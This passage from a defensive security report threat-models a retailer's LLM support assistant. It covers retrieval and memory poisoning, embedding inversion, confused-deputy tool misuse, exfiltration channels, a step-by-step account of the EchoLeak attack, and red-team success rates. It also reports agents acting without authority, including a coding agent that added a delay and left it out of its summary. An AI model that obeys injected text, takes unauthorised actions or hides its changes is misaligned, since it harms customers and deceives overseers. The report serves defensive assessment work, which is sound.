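| The email itself | Make arbitrary changes |
| The company's stored documents and mail | Contribute |
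| The vector database | Contribute, once the software indexes the email |
| The prompt | Contribute, when a question brings up the email |
| The answer | Influence |

The outsider needs no account, and access controls on the database don't block the email, because the company's own software brings it in. The email also bypasses the filter before the model if that filter checks only the employee's question. The case study's diagram marks data poisoning as a possible attack, and its table mentions fake data during processing. But for the company's documents and mail, the table lists only reading and writing, so a reader could conclude that keeping intruders out is enough.

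The case study also omits the step for closed components. An assessor would have to state who could have altered the language model and the embedding model (which produces the numerical representations) before the company installed them, and give reasons for that judgement. The assessor would have to do the same for the data used to adapt the language model to the company. If that data includes email, the outsider can contribute to training too.

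That possibility shows a weakness in the matching. The backdoor is listed as requiring limited changes to the input, and the outsider can only contribute to the input, which counts as less access. A strict comparison would therefore put the attack out of scope. Yet an email containing the trigger phrase could activate a backdoor in a language model without changing anyone else's text. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues derived the requirement from an image classifier, where the attacker overlays a pattern on a picture. An assessor who borrows an attack description should check what kind of system it was written for.

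A more basic limit for the retailer is that the procedure goes through the known assets in each stage, so it misses any memory store that nobody has identified. The eight types also leave out much of what an assistant can affect. A request to a tool is an output, but the refund and the account it is paid from belong to none of the types. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues themselves add command-line access, files and login credentials to the list in their other example, a programming agent.

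Attack-first work has the opposite weakness: it can reveal parts the team forgot, but it finds only attacks that someone has already described. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches. With partial access, it makes sense to trace the prompt first, use the eight types to look for missing rows, and then go through the catalogues row by row.

### Seven layers and four timings

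Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that catalogues sorted by attack type don't show where to put a defence. In one incident, an email tool secretly copied messages to an outsider. In another, a project file led GitHub Copilot to run an attacker's code. An older edition of OWASP's list puts both under "insecure plugin design", but the first calls for checks on what a company installs and the second for isolation of what tools return. Chu instead divides an agent into seven layers. The right-hand column shows how well this division works with the retailer's partial knowledge.

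| Layer | What it covers | What the retailer can place there |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The trained model | The rented model, version unknown |
| Cognitive | Plans and reasoning | Nothing |
| Memory | Stored and retrieved context | Help-centre index, memory placeholder |
| Tool execution | Tools and their results | Order tool, email replies |
| Coordination | Messages between agents | Nothing |
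| Ecosystem | Packages, tool servers, model files | The provider's name |
| Governance | Logs and accountability | Conversation log, found by tracing |

The layers are mainly useful for finding gaps in the list. The team had never asked whether the assistant passes difficult chats to another agent, which is common enough in customer support to justify a placeholder in the list. The layers are less useful for classifying a feature that the team can see only from outside. For example, if the assistant greets a returning customer by name, the name may come from memory or from the order tool, and the feature's layer depends on the source.

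Chu also proves that a defence that reads only one layer's data can't detect an attack whose payload stays entirely in another layer. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it often doesn't apply to prompt injection. A sentence planted in a help page, for example, passes through the index and the prompt, and perhaps into a tool request, so a filter at any of these points has some chance of catching it.

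The survey's four timings are easier to use without the architecture. They classify an attack by the delay between planting and harm:

- within a single call to the model
- later in the same session
- in a later session, through something the system stored
- with no limit set by sessions, either because behaviour drifts gradually or because a trigger lies dormant in the model or another supplied component

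For each row that an outsider can write to, the team asks how long a planted sentence could remain there before it takes effect. A chat message can take effect at once, while text in the help-centre index can remain there until any customer's question retrieves it. The answers affect the test plan, because an afternoon of testing in a single chat session can't reveal harm that appears in a later one.

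Chu placed 116 papers on a grid of layers and timings, some in more than one cell. Only 9 of the 144 placements combined the top three layers with the two slowest timings, and none of the surveyed benchmarks tested those timings. One person classified all the papers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that published test results will help the retailer little with slow attacks.

### A graph of causes

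Dehghantanha uses a causal threat graph to show how an attack moves from one element to the next, which a table of elements doesn't show. Each node is a stage or state of the system, and each arrow means that a compromise of one node can cause a compromise of the next. The assessor labels each arrow with the attacker's technique and the conditions it requires, and marks where a defence could block it.

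One path in the retailer's graph runs from a customer's message to the prompt, the model, the order tool and then a changed order. The last arrow exists only if the tool's account can change orders, so the team labels it "A2(a) false". T1 has two paths, labelled "A1 false" and "A3 false", and the team must cut both to rule out T1.

Dehghantanha also defines a measure called privilege-escalation distance. If U is the set of untrusted inputs and Π the set of privileged actions, it is

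PED = min dist(u, π), over all u in U and π in Π,

where dist(u, π) is the number of arrows on the shortest path from input u to action π. A higher number is supposed to mean more barriers. On the path just described, the distance from the message to a changed order is four if A2(a) is false. If A2(a) is true and no other path exists, the distance is infinite. An assessor with partial knowledge should therefore calculate the distance twice, once with every uncertain arrow included and once without them, and report both results.

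Even then, the number depends on how someone drew the graph. Splitting prompt assembly into two boxes would raise the distance to five without making anyone safer, and the arrow from the prompt to the model adds to the distance even though it isn't a barrier. The labels on the arrows are more useful to the retailer than the count, because they show which questions to the vendor could help rule out a path. This only works for paths through parts that someone has drawn.

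### The retailer's first surface table

The team combines its traces with the elements it found using the checklists. All entries are invented, and an identifier such as A3 means the answer depends on that assumption.

| Element | Who can write to it | Who can read it | How long it lasts | Authority it could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Anyone using the chat window | Vendor and model provider | The session, longer if the vendor keeps a log | The assistant's tools |
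| Help-centre index | Help-centre editors and index engineers (A3) | Customers, through answers | Until someone edits it | The assistant's tools, in any customer's session |
| Order records, with delivery notes | Customers, gift senders and staff | Staff; through the assistant, the logged-in customer (A2b) | Years | The assistant's tools, when it looks up the order |
| Tool descriptions (new) | Unknown | Unknown; the team assumes attackers can | Unknown | The assistant's tools, in every session that offers them |
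| Memory between sessions (placeholder) | Unknown | The same customer only (A1) | Unknown | The assistant's tools, in later sessions |
| Rented model | Provider (A6); perhaps the public, through training data | Provider; outsiders can infer some properties | Until the provider changes it (A5) | The assistant's tools, in every session |
| Order tool | The model, by sending requests | The model receives the results | Any change to an order may be permanent | The vendor's database account (A2a) |
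| Chat reply | The model | The customer; outside websites if A4 is false | Unknown | The customer's browser |
| Email replies | The model | Unknown | Permanent once sent | The retailer's name |
| Conversation log (new placeholder) | Chat service | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Other agents (new placeholder) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

With the three new rows, the team can also ask the vendor who writes the tool descriptions, who or what reads saved conversations, and whether another agent ever takes over a chat.

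## Retrieval and memory as attack surface

The help-centre index and the memory placeholder in the retailer's surface table both hold text written before the current conversation. Adding harmful text to such a store is called poisoning. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) names product reviews and support tickets as possible entry points, and a retailer has many of both.

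### From help page to prompt

Before a help page reaches the model, software collects it, extracts the text and splits it into passages of perhaps a few hundred characters. An embedding model converts each passage into a numerical representation called a vector, and the index stores the vectors. When a customer asks a question, the software converts the question the same way and finds the passages with the most similar vectors. An access filter may remove passages that the customer shouldn't see. Another model, the reranker, may compare the question with each remaining passage and put the best ones first. Prompt assembly then inserts the top few passages into the model's prompt.

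| Stage | What an attacker could alter or read | What the assessor must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Write a page, comment, review or ticket that the system copies | Which sources feed the index, and who can write to each |
| Ingestion | Hide text that reviewers don't see but the software extracts | Whether anyone checks the extracted text, and whether the page's permissions travel with it |
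| Splitting | Write a passage that works alone, without the warning elsewhere on the page | How long passages are, and whether each keeps its source and date |
| Embedding | Word a text so that its vector resembles likely questions | Which model does this, who runs it and what it keeps |
| Index | Change entries with a stolen password, or rebuild text from stolen vectors | Who can read and write, and whether other companies share the index |
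| Access filter | Read other people's passages if the filter is missing or its labels are wrong | When the check happens, and whose identity it uses |
| Ranking | Push a planted passage above genuine ones | Whether there is a reranker, and how many passages reach the prompt |
| Insertion | Give the model instructions or false facts | How the prompt marks retrieved text, and which tools the model can call after reading it |

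Text can be recovered from the vectors in an index, a risk teams can easily underestimate because vectors look meaningless. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) rebuilt texts of 60 to 80 characters from their vectors. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, apart from capitals and spacing. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), the known methods need either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. Anyone can buy access to a commercial model, so stealing the vectors is usually the harder part.

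*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that anyone who can read the vector store can read the documents. The measurements don't quite support that, since more than half of even these short texts weren't recovered exactly. It is still a sensible working rule, because systems need the original passages to assemble prompts, and many store them beside the vectors. The risk would matter more for an index of old conversations than for the retailer's help pages, which are public.

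### Poisoning an index

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack that most later work uses for comparison. For the attack to work, the search must select a planted text for the target question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. Each planted text joins two pieces, one written to meet each condition. The model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions when the database held five planted texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones. The attacker could add texts and knew the questions in advance, but couldn't read the database or query the model or the search software.

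Write access is the more demanding assumption. It is realistic for an index of public web pages, but much less so for a help centre that only staff can edit.

An attack can also depend on predicting the question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a simple attack that plants one text per question. This attack fails if someone asks a related question that isn't a paraphrase of the expected one, so the paper also describes a second version with more general false information. The need to predict questions gives a shop little protection, since anyone can guess that customers will ask how to get a refund.

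The size of the test index also affects the results. The main experiment in *ToxicRAG* (2026) also planted a single document and drew on the same collection of about 2.68 million texts, but it indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages for 100 questions, so the planted document had very little competition. This is a poor model of the web, but perhaps a fair one of a small help centre with one page per topic.

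Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, repeated the older attacks with splitting and reranking added. Against GPT-4o, the success rate of PoisonedRAG fell from 88% to 13%, because splitting broke up the planted texts and rerankers preferred passages that answered the question on their own. They then designed an attack for the whole process, which succeeded at least 88% of the time across three sets of questions and six models. It requires an attacker who can add or change a limited number of documents and has either open-source models similar to the victim's or access to the reranker's scores. When they stopped optimising for the reranker, success against GPT-4o fell from 92% to 56%. An assessor who relies on reranking is therefore assuming that the attacker has not optimised for it, and that assumption belongs in the register.

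A planted passage may still fail once the model has read it. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested 15 attack scenarios on five models, assuming that the planted text had reached the prompt. Seven succeeded against GPT-5.3 and 14 against Llama 4. Fifteen scenarios are too few for precise rates. The very low injection rates reported for the newest models may not apply here, because a planted passage needn't contain an instruction. A model that ignores commands in a help page may still repeat a wrong refund limit from it.

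### Leaks that need no injection

An index can disclose documents when everyone asks honest questions. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, explain that search software ranks passages by relevance, which has nothing to do with permission. For a user u and a question q, a safe search over documents D returns only

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit},

where θ is the minimum relevance and P is the access policy. An index that ignores permissions applies only the first condition. If the retailer's index contained an unpublished page about next month's prices, a customer who asked about discounts might well receive it. The vendor also serves other companies, and their documents could be in the same index.

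Arceo and Narsing created three fictional departments with 100 documents each and asked 300 questions on behalf of users who weren't allowed to see the answers. Without a permission check, 98–100% of the questions returned at least one forbidden passage; with the check, none did. The check also stopped all 90 questions that contained prompt injections, because the search software enforces it regardless of the question's wording. The leak rate without the check is high because the questions targeted forbidden documents in a small collection, so it doesn't predict how often ordinary customers would see one.

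Many systems check permissions only after the search. According to the documentation of OpenFGA, an access-control tool, this is the most common approach and keeps forbidden documents away from the model. Arceo and Narsing also found no leaks, but the search became almost useless in a large index because forbidden passages filled the list of candidates. After the filter removed them, the share of relevant passages among the top five was 100% in an index of 100 passages and 0.2% in one of 50,000. Searching only permitted passages avoids this problem.

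The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites a much worse result for the same order, with forbidden text exposed in 86.1% of queries. The two findings probably measure exposure at different points. According to *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), the study behind the 86.1% figure argues that permission checks must come before any learned component. A reranker that reads forbidden passages before the filter removes them would break that rule, even if the customer never saw the text.

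Late filtering can also leak data in subtler ways. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes an attack that recovers hidden database contents from response times and details of the responses. The attacker has to run complex queries, though, and a chat window gives only crude control over them.

Even an early check depends on correct labels. The survey cites one system that leaked nothing in 1,000 queries when its labels were correct, and other defences that remained vulnerable when 5–10% of labels were wrong. Order records need finer checks than whole documents. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends three separate checks outside the model: whose record it is, which business area it belongs to and which fields the user may see. The retailer should ask about all three when it verifies A2(b), the assumption that order lookup returns only the logged-in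 customer's orders.

### The life of a memory entry

Outsiders may find it easier to get text into memory than into an index, because the assistant itself writes to memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways this happens. The assistant may obey an explicit request to remember something, follow a standing instruction to save useful information, or summarise a long conversation to save space. Some agents also turn a completed task into a procedure for next time, which is riskier because the saved text directly controls later actions.

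| Stage | What an attacker could alter or read | What the assessor must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Get a false fact or an instruction saved from a message, an order note or a tool result | What triggers a save, which text it can include and whether anyone approves it |
| Storage | Read or edit entries through a stolen account or a badly configured store | Who has access, and whether each entry keeps its author and date |
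| Selection | Word an entry so that common questions bring it up | How the system chooses entries, and whether it loads some in every session |
| Reuse | Have the model treat a stranger's claim as the customer's wish or as permission | Which actions a remembered statement can justify without a new check |
| Deletion | Leave copies that survive when someone removes the original | Whether deletion reaches summaries, copies and backups |

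The answers mean different things depending on who shares the memory. If the assistant keeps separate memory for each customer, an attacker has to get text into a particular customer's conversations, for instance through a gift message on an order, and any harm is mostly limited to that customer.

If the whole organisation shares one memory, anyone who can chat with the assistant may be able to add something to that memory that the assistant later uses for everyone else. The assistant may also repeat one customer's details to another. One person's data is also harder to delete, since a shared summary can mix the words of several people.

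When several agents share memory, the agent that reads an entry may have more power than the one that wrote it. A chat agent might save "customer is entitled to a full refund", and a refund agent might act on it without knowing that the claim came only from the customer. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* proposes that software for shared memory record who was present when it saved an entry, and use that entry later only if everyone now present belonged to the original group. If the software can't establish who is present, it uses only public entries.

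### Poisoning a memory

Some early experiments gave the attacker direct access to the memory store. In MINJA, a later attack, the attacker only needs to be able to send the agent messages. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites MINJA's results but says they come largely from idealised settings. *MemPoison* (2026) says MINJA needs specially written text for each target question. An attacker who can only chat in their own account can reach other users only if memory is shared, so this kind of attack would work against the retailer's other users only if A1 is false.

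In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) studied an attacker who can only send email. In their example, a message says that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant saves this, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the email to the attacker. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added one harmful passage to a tool result and tracked that passage through later sessions.

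| Experiment | System | Attacker's access | Planted items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | Several agents with memory | Sends messages to the agent | Separate text for each target question | Over 95% stored; over 70% success on most datasets |
| Torres and colleagues | Five agent designs, four models | Sends email | One disguised email per attack | About 98% stored; about 60% later activated |
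| Dash and colleagues | Two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes | Controls outside content that the agent reads | Varies; some attacks repeat a claim | About 50% success on average |
| Yang and colleagues | Five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna | Controls part of one tool result | One passage | 61–99% stored; 15–46% of runs had at least one later session affected |

The rates measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides an attack into writing, retrieval and use, all of which must succeed. Yang and colleagues' figures show how much the last two steps can reduce the effect. A memory system called A-MEM retrieved the planted text in 89.8% of later tasks, and the text changed the agent's behaviour in 23.4% of those, or 21.0% of all later tasks. Another system, Graphiti,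 stored the text almost as often but retrieved it in only 33.4% of later tasks, so the text changed the agent's behaviour in 7.8% of all later tasks.

Knowing the memory system helps an attacker. When Yang and colleagues gave an LLM a description of each system and let it improve the planted text through trial runs, the share of affected runs rose from 15–46% to 30–71%. An outsider may not have that description, although the five systems are open source. In another test, where each memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the share ranged from zero to 45%, depending on the system. The retailer can't tell which result is closest to its own case until it knows what kind of memory the vendor uses, if any.

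Planted text can also spread, because the agent may save a new entry after acting on a planted one. With the improved attack on A-MEM, 63% of the later tasks that retrieved planted text pulled in at least one of these newer copies. Deleting the original entry would have left those copies in place.

Commercial products have had the same problem. Dash and colleagues list cases involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. In February 2026, Microsoft's security team reported that people were manipulating AI memory for profit, which it called "AI Recommendation Poisoning". These cases are good evidence that attacks on memory also happen outside test systems, but they don't show how often such attempts succeed.

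### How well the defences hold up

For retrieval stores, OWASP recommends enforcing permissions in the database, checking incoming data, and monitoring for poisoning and for attempts to reconstruct text from vectors. Enforcing permissions has the best measured support, but it only stops people from reading what they shouldn't, so a customer who is allowed to read the refund policy will also receive a poisoned version of it.

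Defences that judge content have done less well. Nie and colleagues tried four defences designed for poisoned retrieval, and their attack still succeeded 65–86% of the time. Dash and colleagues found that existing prompt-injection defences miss some memory attacks because a plausible false fact contains nothing that looks like a command. *Semantic Chameleon* tested an attack that needs its planted texts to be retrieved together, and combining vector search with keyword search cut its success rate from 38% to zero. Nie and colleagues' work on reranking is a reason for caution about that result, since an attacker who knows about the extra step can plan for it.

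To protect memory, Torres and colleagues combined a stricter policy on what the agent saves with a screen on what it retrieves. They report far fewer successful attacks with little loss of usefulness, though they tested the defence against an attack they had designed. Another approach is to keep a remembered permission only if someone with authority wrote the original message. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) found that this removed most false permissions. In tests on a sample of 30 that got through, the agent took an unauthorised action in 58 of 60 trials. Someone with authority had written the original messages, but the memory had changed what they authorised or kept a permission that no longer applied. When the memory was accurate, the agent took no unauthorised actions.

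The retailer would therefore do best with two measures that don't depend on recognising malicious text: limiting who can write to each data store, and having ordinary software check every refund against current records, whatever the assistant's memory contains.

### Questions that settle the most

The team can't ask the vendor about all 13 stages at once and expect careful answers. Six questions cover most of the uncertainty.

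| Question | An answer that adds to the surface | An answer that removes something |
|---|---|---|
| 1. When a conversation starts, how does the software decide which saved entries to load? | It loads shared entries: every customer may be a writer and a victim | It loads none, or only those of the logged-in customer: the route between customers through memory goes |
| 2. What can trigger a save, and from which text? | Order notes or tool results count: people outside the chat can write to memory | Only a form that the customer fills in: the routes through notes and tool results go |
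| 3. Which pages and fields does the index copy? | Comments, reviews or old chats: customers can write to the index | Only pages that staff write: those routes go, but careless or malicious staff remain |
| 4. Which accounts can change the index directly? | A shared password or another supplier's account | A short list of named engineers |
| 5. Does the index hold anything that isn't public, and where does the permission check happen? | Drafts or other companies' pages, with a late check or none | Only this retailer's public pages: disclosure through the index hardly matters |
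| 6. Can retrieved or remembered text lead to a tool call without a separate check? | Yes: planted text could change orders, pay refunds or send data out | No: the main remaining harm is a false or misleading reply |

A salesperson's "no" to question 1 wouldn't meet the threshold that the team set for exclusions.

Question 1 is more useful for checking A1 (that no memory is shared between customers' sessions) than asking whether the assistant has a memory. A "yes" to the latter would leave A1 undecided, whereas the loading rule determines whether A1 is true. The team should also ask how the software identifies the logged-in customer, because separate memories won't help if a stranger can chat under someone else's name. Question 2 doesn't affect A1, but it is relevant to the threat from malicious order notes, which A1 doesn't rule out.

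A3 is that only help-centre editors and index engineers can add or change text in the index. Checking it requires both question 3 and question 4, because a list of accounts wouldn't reveal copied comments or saved conversations.

The published success rates shouldn't change the team's estimate of 0.6 for A3. Nearly all the retrieval experiments begin by giving the attacker write access, so they show what could happen if A3 is false but not whether it is false. A 13% success rate is therefore no reason to be more confident in A3. Until the vendor answers, the estimates for A1 and A3 stay as they are, and T1 remains on the list.

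## Tools, connected agents and outgoing channels

An instruction planted in a help page or gift message can do harm only through what the assistant says or does. The vendor hasn't yet answered the retailer's questions about memory and retrieval, but the team can already list what the assistant might do if it followed the instruction.

### The tool inventory

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to treat each tool connection as a grant of power and to record the effect they expect from it. The inventory needs a row for each action rather than each tool, because approving a familiar service doesn't mean approving everything it can do.

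| Action | Reach | Identity and credentials | Approval enforced outside the model | Reversible? | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Every customer's orders if A2(b) is false | Vendor's database account | None known | No, once a stranger has read the data | Vendor's servers and retailer's database |
| Change or cancel an order, if A2(a) is false | Every order | The same account | Unknown | Usually, until dispatch | Vendor's servers and retailer's database |
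| Pay a refund (unconfirmed) | Retailer's payment account | Unknown | Unknown | Rarely | Unknown |
| Send an email | Unknown recipients | Retailer's name, account unknown | None known for single emails; a console switch, now off, controls the feature | No | Vendor's servers (assumed) |
| Pass a chat to another agent (placeholder) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

An approval belongs in the fourth column only if something other than the model enforces it, such as payment software that rejects payments over €20 without a supervisor's login. If the approval requirement is only an instruction in the system prompt, injected text may cause the model to skip it.

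OpenAI calls the worst outcome an agent can produce before someone or something independent has to decide the "maximum completed effect". If the approval column is marked "unknown", the team assumes there is no approval. For refunds, the maximum is then whatever the payment account allows.

The last column shows who can change or stop an action. The retailer can restrict the database account, but only the vendor can add a payment limit to software on the vendor's servers.

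The team also has to consider combinations of actions. Reading orders and sending email may each be acceptable alone, but together they can disclose a customer's address to a stranger. Having a person approve every email limits what leaves by email, but by then the model has already read the address and could send it through another channel.

### Confused deputies

An assistant that can change orders could become a confused deputy, changing them on behalf of a stranger. Suppose the stranger sends a customer a gift and writes an instruction in the gift message for the assistant to cancel the customer's other orders. The customer asks when the gift will arrive. The assistant reads the order record, the model requests the cancellations, and the order tool logs in to the database with the vendor's account. If A2(a) is false, that account has permission to cancel orders, so the database cancels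 them. The stranger needs no password, and every access check works as designed.

Dehghantanha classifies this as privilege escalation. Access checks miss it because a credential identifies the program making a request but not why the program is making it. According to OpenAI, a request should establish who is acting, on whose behalf, for what purpose and within what limits, and how another system can verify all this. The vendor's database account establishes only who is acting.

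One remedy is to give the order tool a short-lived credential that covers one customer and one task. The database could then refuse to open other customers' orders whatever the model requested, which would make A2(b) true by design. The credential wouldn't protect the orders in the example, because the customer is entitled to cancel them. To prevent that attack, the retailer could require customers to confirm each cancellation on a page that the model doesn't control.

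### Outgoing channels

Some outgoing channels don't look like ways to send anything. The address of any web request, not just one for an image, can carry data, so a tool that only reads web pages can leak a customer's postcode. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that even a link offered to the user can pass on stolen data.

| Channel | How data or effects get out | What the retailer's team checks |
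|---|---|---|
| Email | In the text, or through images that the recipient's mail program loads | Who sets the recipients, and whether the model can add images |
| Web requests by tools | In the address or the body of the request | Whether any tool makes them, and to which sites |
| Links in a reply | In the address, when the customer clicks | Which links the chat window displays |
| Images and link previews | In the address, as soon as the reply appears | A4 |
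| Requests to outside tools | In the fields that the model fills in | Which companies receive the requests and keep them |
| Logs | In copies of chats that staff or another supplier can read | Who reads them, and whether any program acts on them |
| Writes that another system reads | In an order note, a file or a saved record | Which people, programs and agents read that text later |
| Refunds and order changes | As money or goods | The approval column of the inventory |

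Assessors can easily miss write operations because nothing seems to leave the system when they happen. Willison describes a GitHub tool server that let an agent read both private code and public issues, which anyone can file. The agent could then open a pull request, a proposed change to the code, that exposed the private code.

A write can also carry instructions to another system. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious code library created a file of project instructions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, followed the file, added a five-minute delay to the program and left the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that the attack adds little to the risk of a compromised library, whose author can already run code on the machine. That answer is reasonable for libraries but not for a gift message, whose author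 can't run code there.

### EchoLeak

The clearest documented example of a leak through an image is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's email and files. The research group Aim Labs found that an outsider could extract confidential data by sending a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack worked:

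1. The outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot. A filter that should catch prompt injections lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work, and retrieval adds the email to a prompt that also contains internal information.
3. The model follows the instructions and writes an image address containing confidential text into its answer. A second filter removes outside links, but it doesn't recognise the format of this one.
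4. The employee's program loads the image automatically. It accepts images only from approved sites, so the address points to an approved Microsoft service, which contacts the attacker's server and passes on the text.

The employee doesn't have to click on anything. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

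EchoLeak is good evidence that prompt injection can leak data without anyone clicking a link, but it doesn't show how often criminals attempt this. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production system. That seems too strong, since Willison (2025) describes it as an extension of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which the data leaks when someone clicks a link.

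EchoLeak also shows a fault in A4, the assumption that the chat window loads no images from outside sites. The team had planned to check A4 by reading the page's rules on image sources. Copilot had such rules, and the attack worked without breaking them. The retailer could therefore find that A4 is true and still be wrong to rule out leaks through images.

The team rewrites the condition: "Nothing in a reply can lead the customer's browser to send data to an outside site through an image, preview or link, directly or through a permitted site." To check this, the website manager also has to list the permitted sites and find out whether any of them will fetch an address that someone else supplies.

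### Connected agents

The team has a placeholder for other agents because the vendor might pass difficult chats to one. Suppose the assistant hands refund requests to a refund agent, which uses a tool server run by a payment company. The team traces what passes at each hand-over, starting with authority.

OpenAI recommends tying each task to the person who started it and exchanging that task's token for narrower credentials as the work proceeds. If the assistant instead passes its own account credentials to the refund agent, that agent gains all of the assistant's permissions. Stopping such a chain requires both ending the task and revoking the token, because ending the task may leave another service with a valid token, and revoking the token doesn't halt work already in progress. The team should ask whether the vendor can do both.

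Messages between agents need the same scrutiny as a customer's text. Hossain and colleagues list message injection and impersonation among the threats that multiple agents introduce. Authentication helps against impersonation because the refund agent can verify that a message came from the assistant. But the message may still contain a sentence from a customer or a gift note, and the refund agent may treat that sentence as an instruction from the assistant.

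The assistant also has to know which agents and tools exist. In some designs the developers fix the list, while in others the assistant searches a directory. Strangers may have written the directory descriptions that the model uses to choose a tool, so a description is an entry point even if nobody uses the tool. OpenAI recommends a register of approved capabilities and a gateway that enforces it, so that a tool doesn't enter production merely because an agent found it.

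A third-party tool server is both an entry point and an outgoing channel, because its results enter the prompt and its operator receives whatever the model sends to the server. The server can also change after the retailer approves it.

An agent can send data out through the channels of another agent it is connected to. Willison reports a demonstration against Google's programming tool Antigravity, in which a poisoned web page led the main agent to collect login credentials and code. The main agent then sent them out by having a second agent, which operated a browser, visit a malicious site. The retailer's assistant could leak data in the same way without web access, if it can call an agent that has such access.

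Researchers have studied these threats much less than injection. Of the 85 papers that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, 66% concerned attacks on what the model reads, and only four (4.7%) concerned weaknesses in actions, such as the misuse of tools. Most of the tests that Baek and colleagues examined involve a single agent, so the retailer has little data for estimating how often an attack would pass from one agent to the next.

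### How often attacks on agents succeed

There is plenty of data on attacks against single agents, with success rates from zero to nearly 100%. The largest public competition with published results ran for a month in spring 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded.

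Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. When the goal was a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% for indirect injections and 4.2% for direct attacks. If the retailer tested its assistant only by typing into the chat window, it would miss indirect injections, which succeeded more often.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan contest, in which 464 participants attempted about 272,000 indirect prompt injections against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. The attack success rate was 4.82% for agents using tools, 3.13% for agents operating a computer screen and 2.51% for coding agents.

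The participants could read the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as upper bounds for single-turn attacks. An attacker targeting the retailer would know less, but could spread an attack over several messages, which the contest didn't allow.

According to Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times and relaunched its platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week Gray Swan challenge against agents in their production software as the largest so far.

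Attacks written by people now work less well against the strongest models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that attacks from the Gray Swan contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, so they built an automated attacker of 16 agents that share notes and see the result of every attempt. In each of 100 scenarios, it tried to get the model to make a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, so that the model couldn't resist simply by recognising danger. The table shows the results with their strongest attacking model, Gemini 4 Argon, alongside the competition results.

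| Test | Attempts | Success rate | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, all 22 models | About 1.8 million in total | 12.7% of sessions | All |
| Dziemian and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 19,600 | 8.5% of attempts | 37 of 37 |
| Dziemian and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | About 12,000 | 0.5% of attempts | 13 of 37 |
| Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon | Up to 320 per scenario | Not given | 34 of 100 |
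| Kurakin and colleagues, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Up to 320 per scenario | Not given | 99 of 100 for each model |

Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants eventually broke about a third of its scenarios. If an attacker can keep trying, the last column is a better guide to the risk than the one before it.

Kurakin and colleagues had switched off Google's defences outside the model. In a separate test with those defences on, a weaker attacker broke 6 of 80 scenarios for the older Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 tries. The two tests used different scenarios, so comparing them doesn't show how much the defences helped.

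*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) found that none of 140 multi-step attacks worked on browser agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. That doesn't rule out a success rate of 1% or 2%, and a result of zero may also depend on the attacker. Against Gemini 4 Argon, attackers using any of three older Gemini models failed in every scenario within 150 tries, while attackers using Argon succeeded in 13 of 100.

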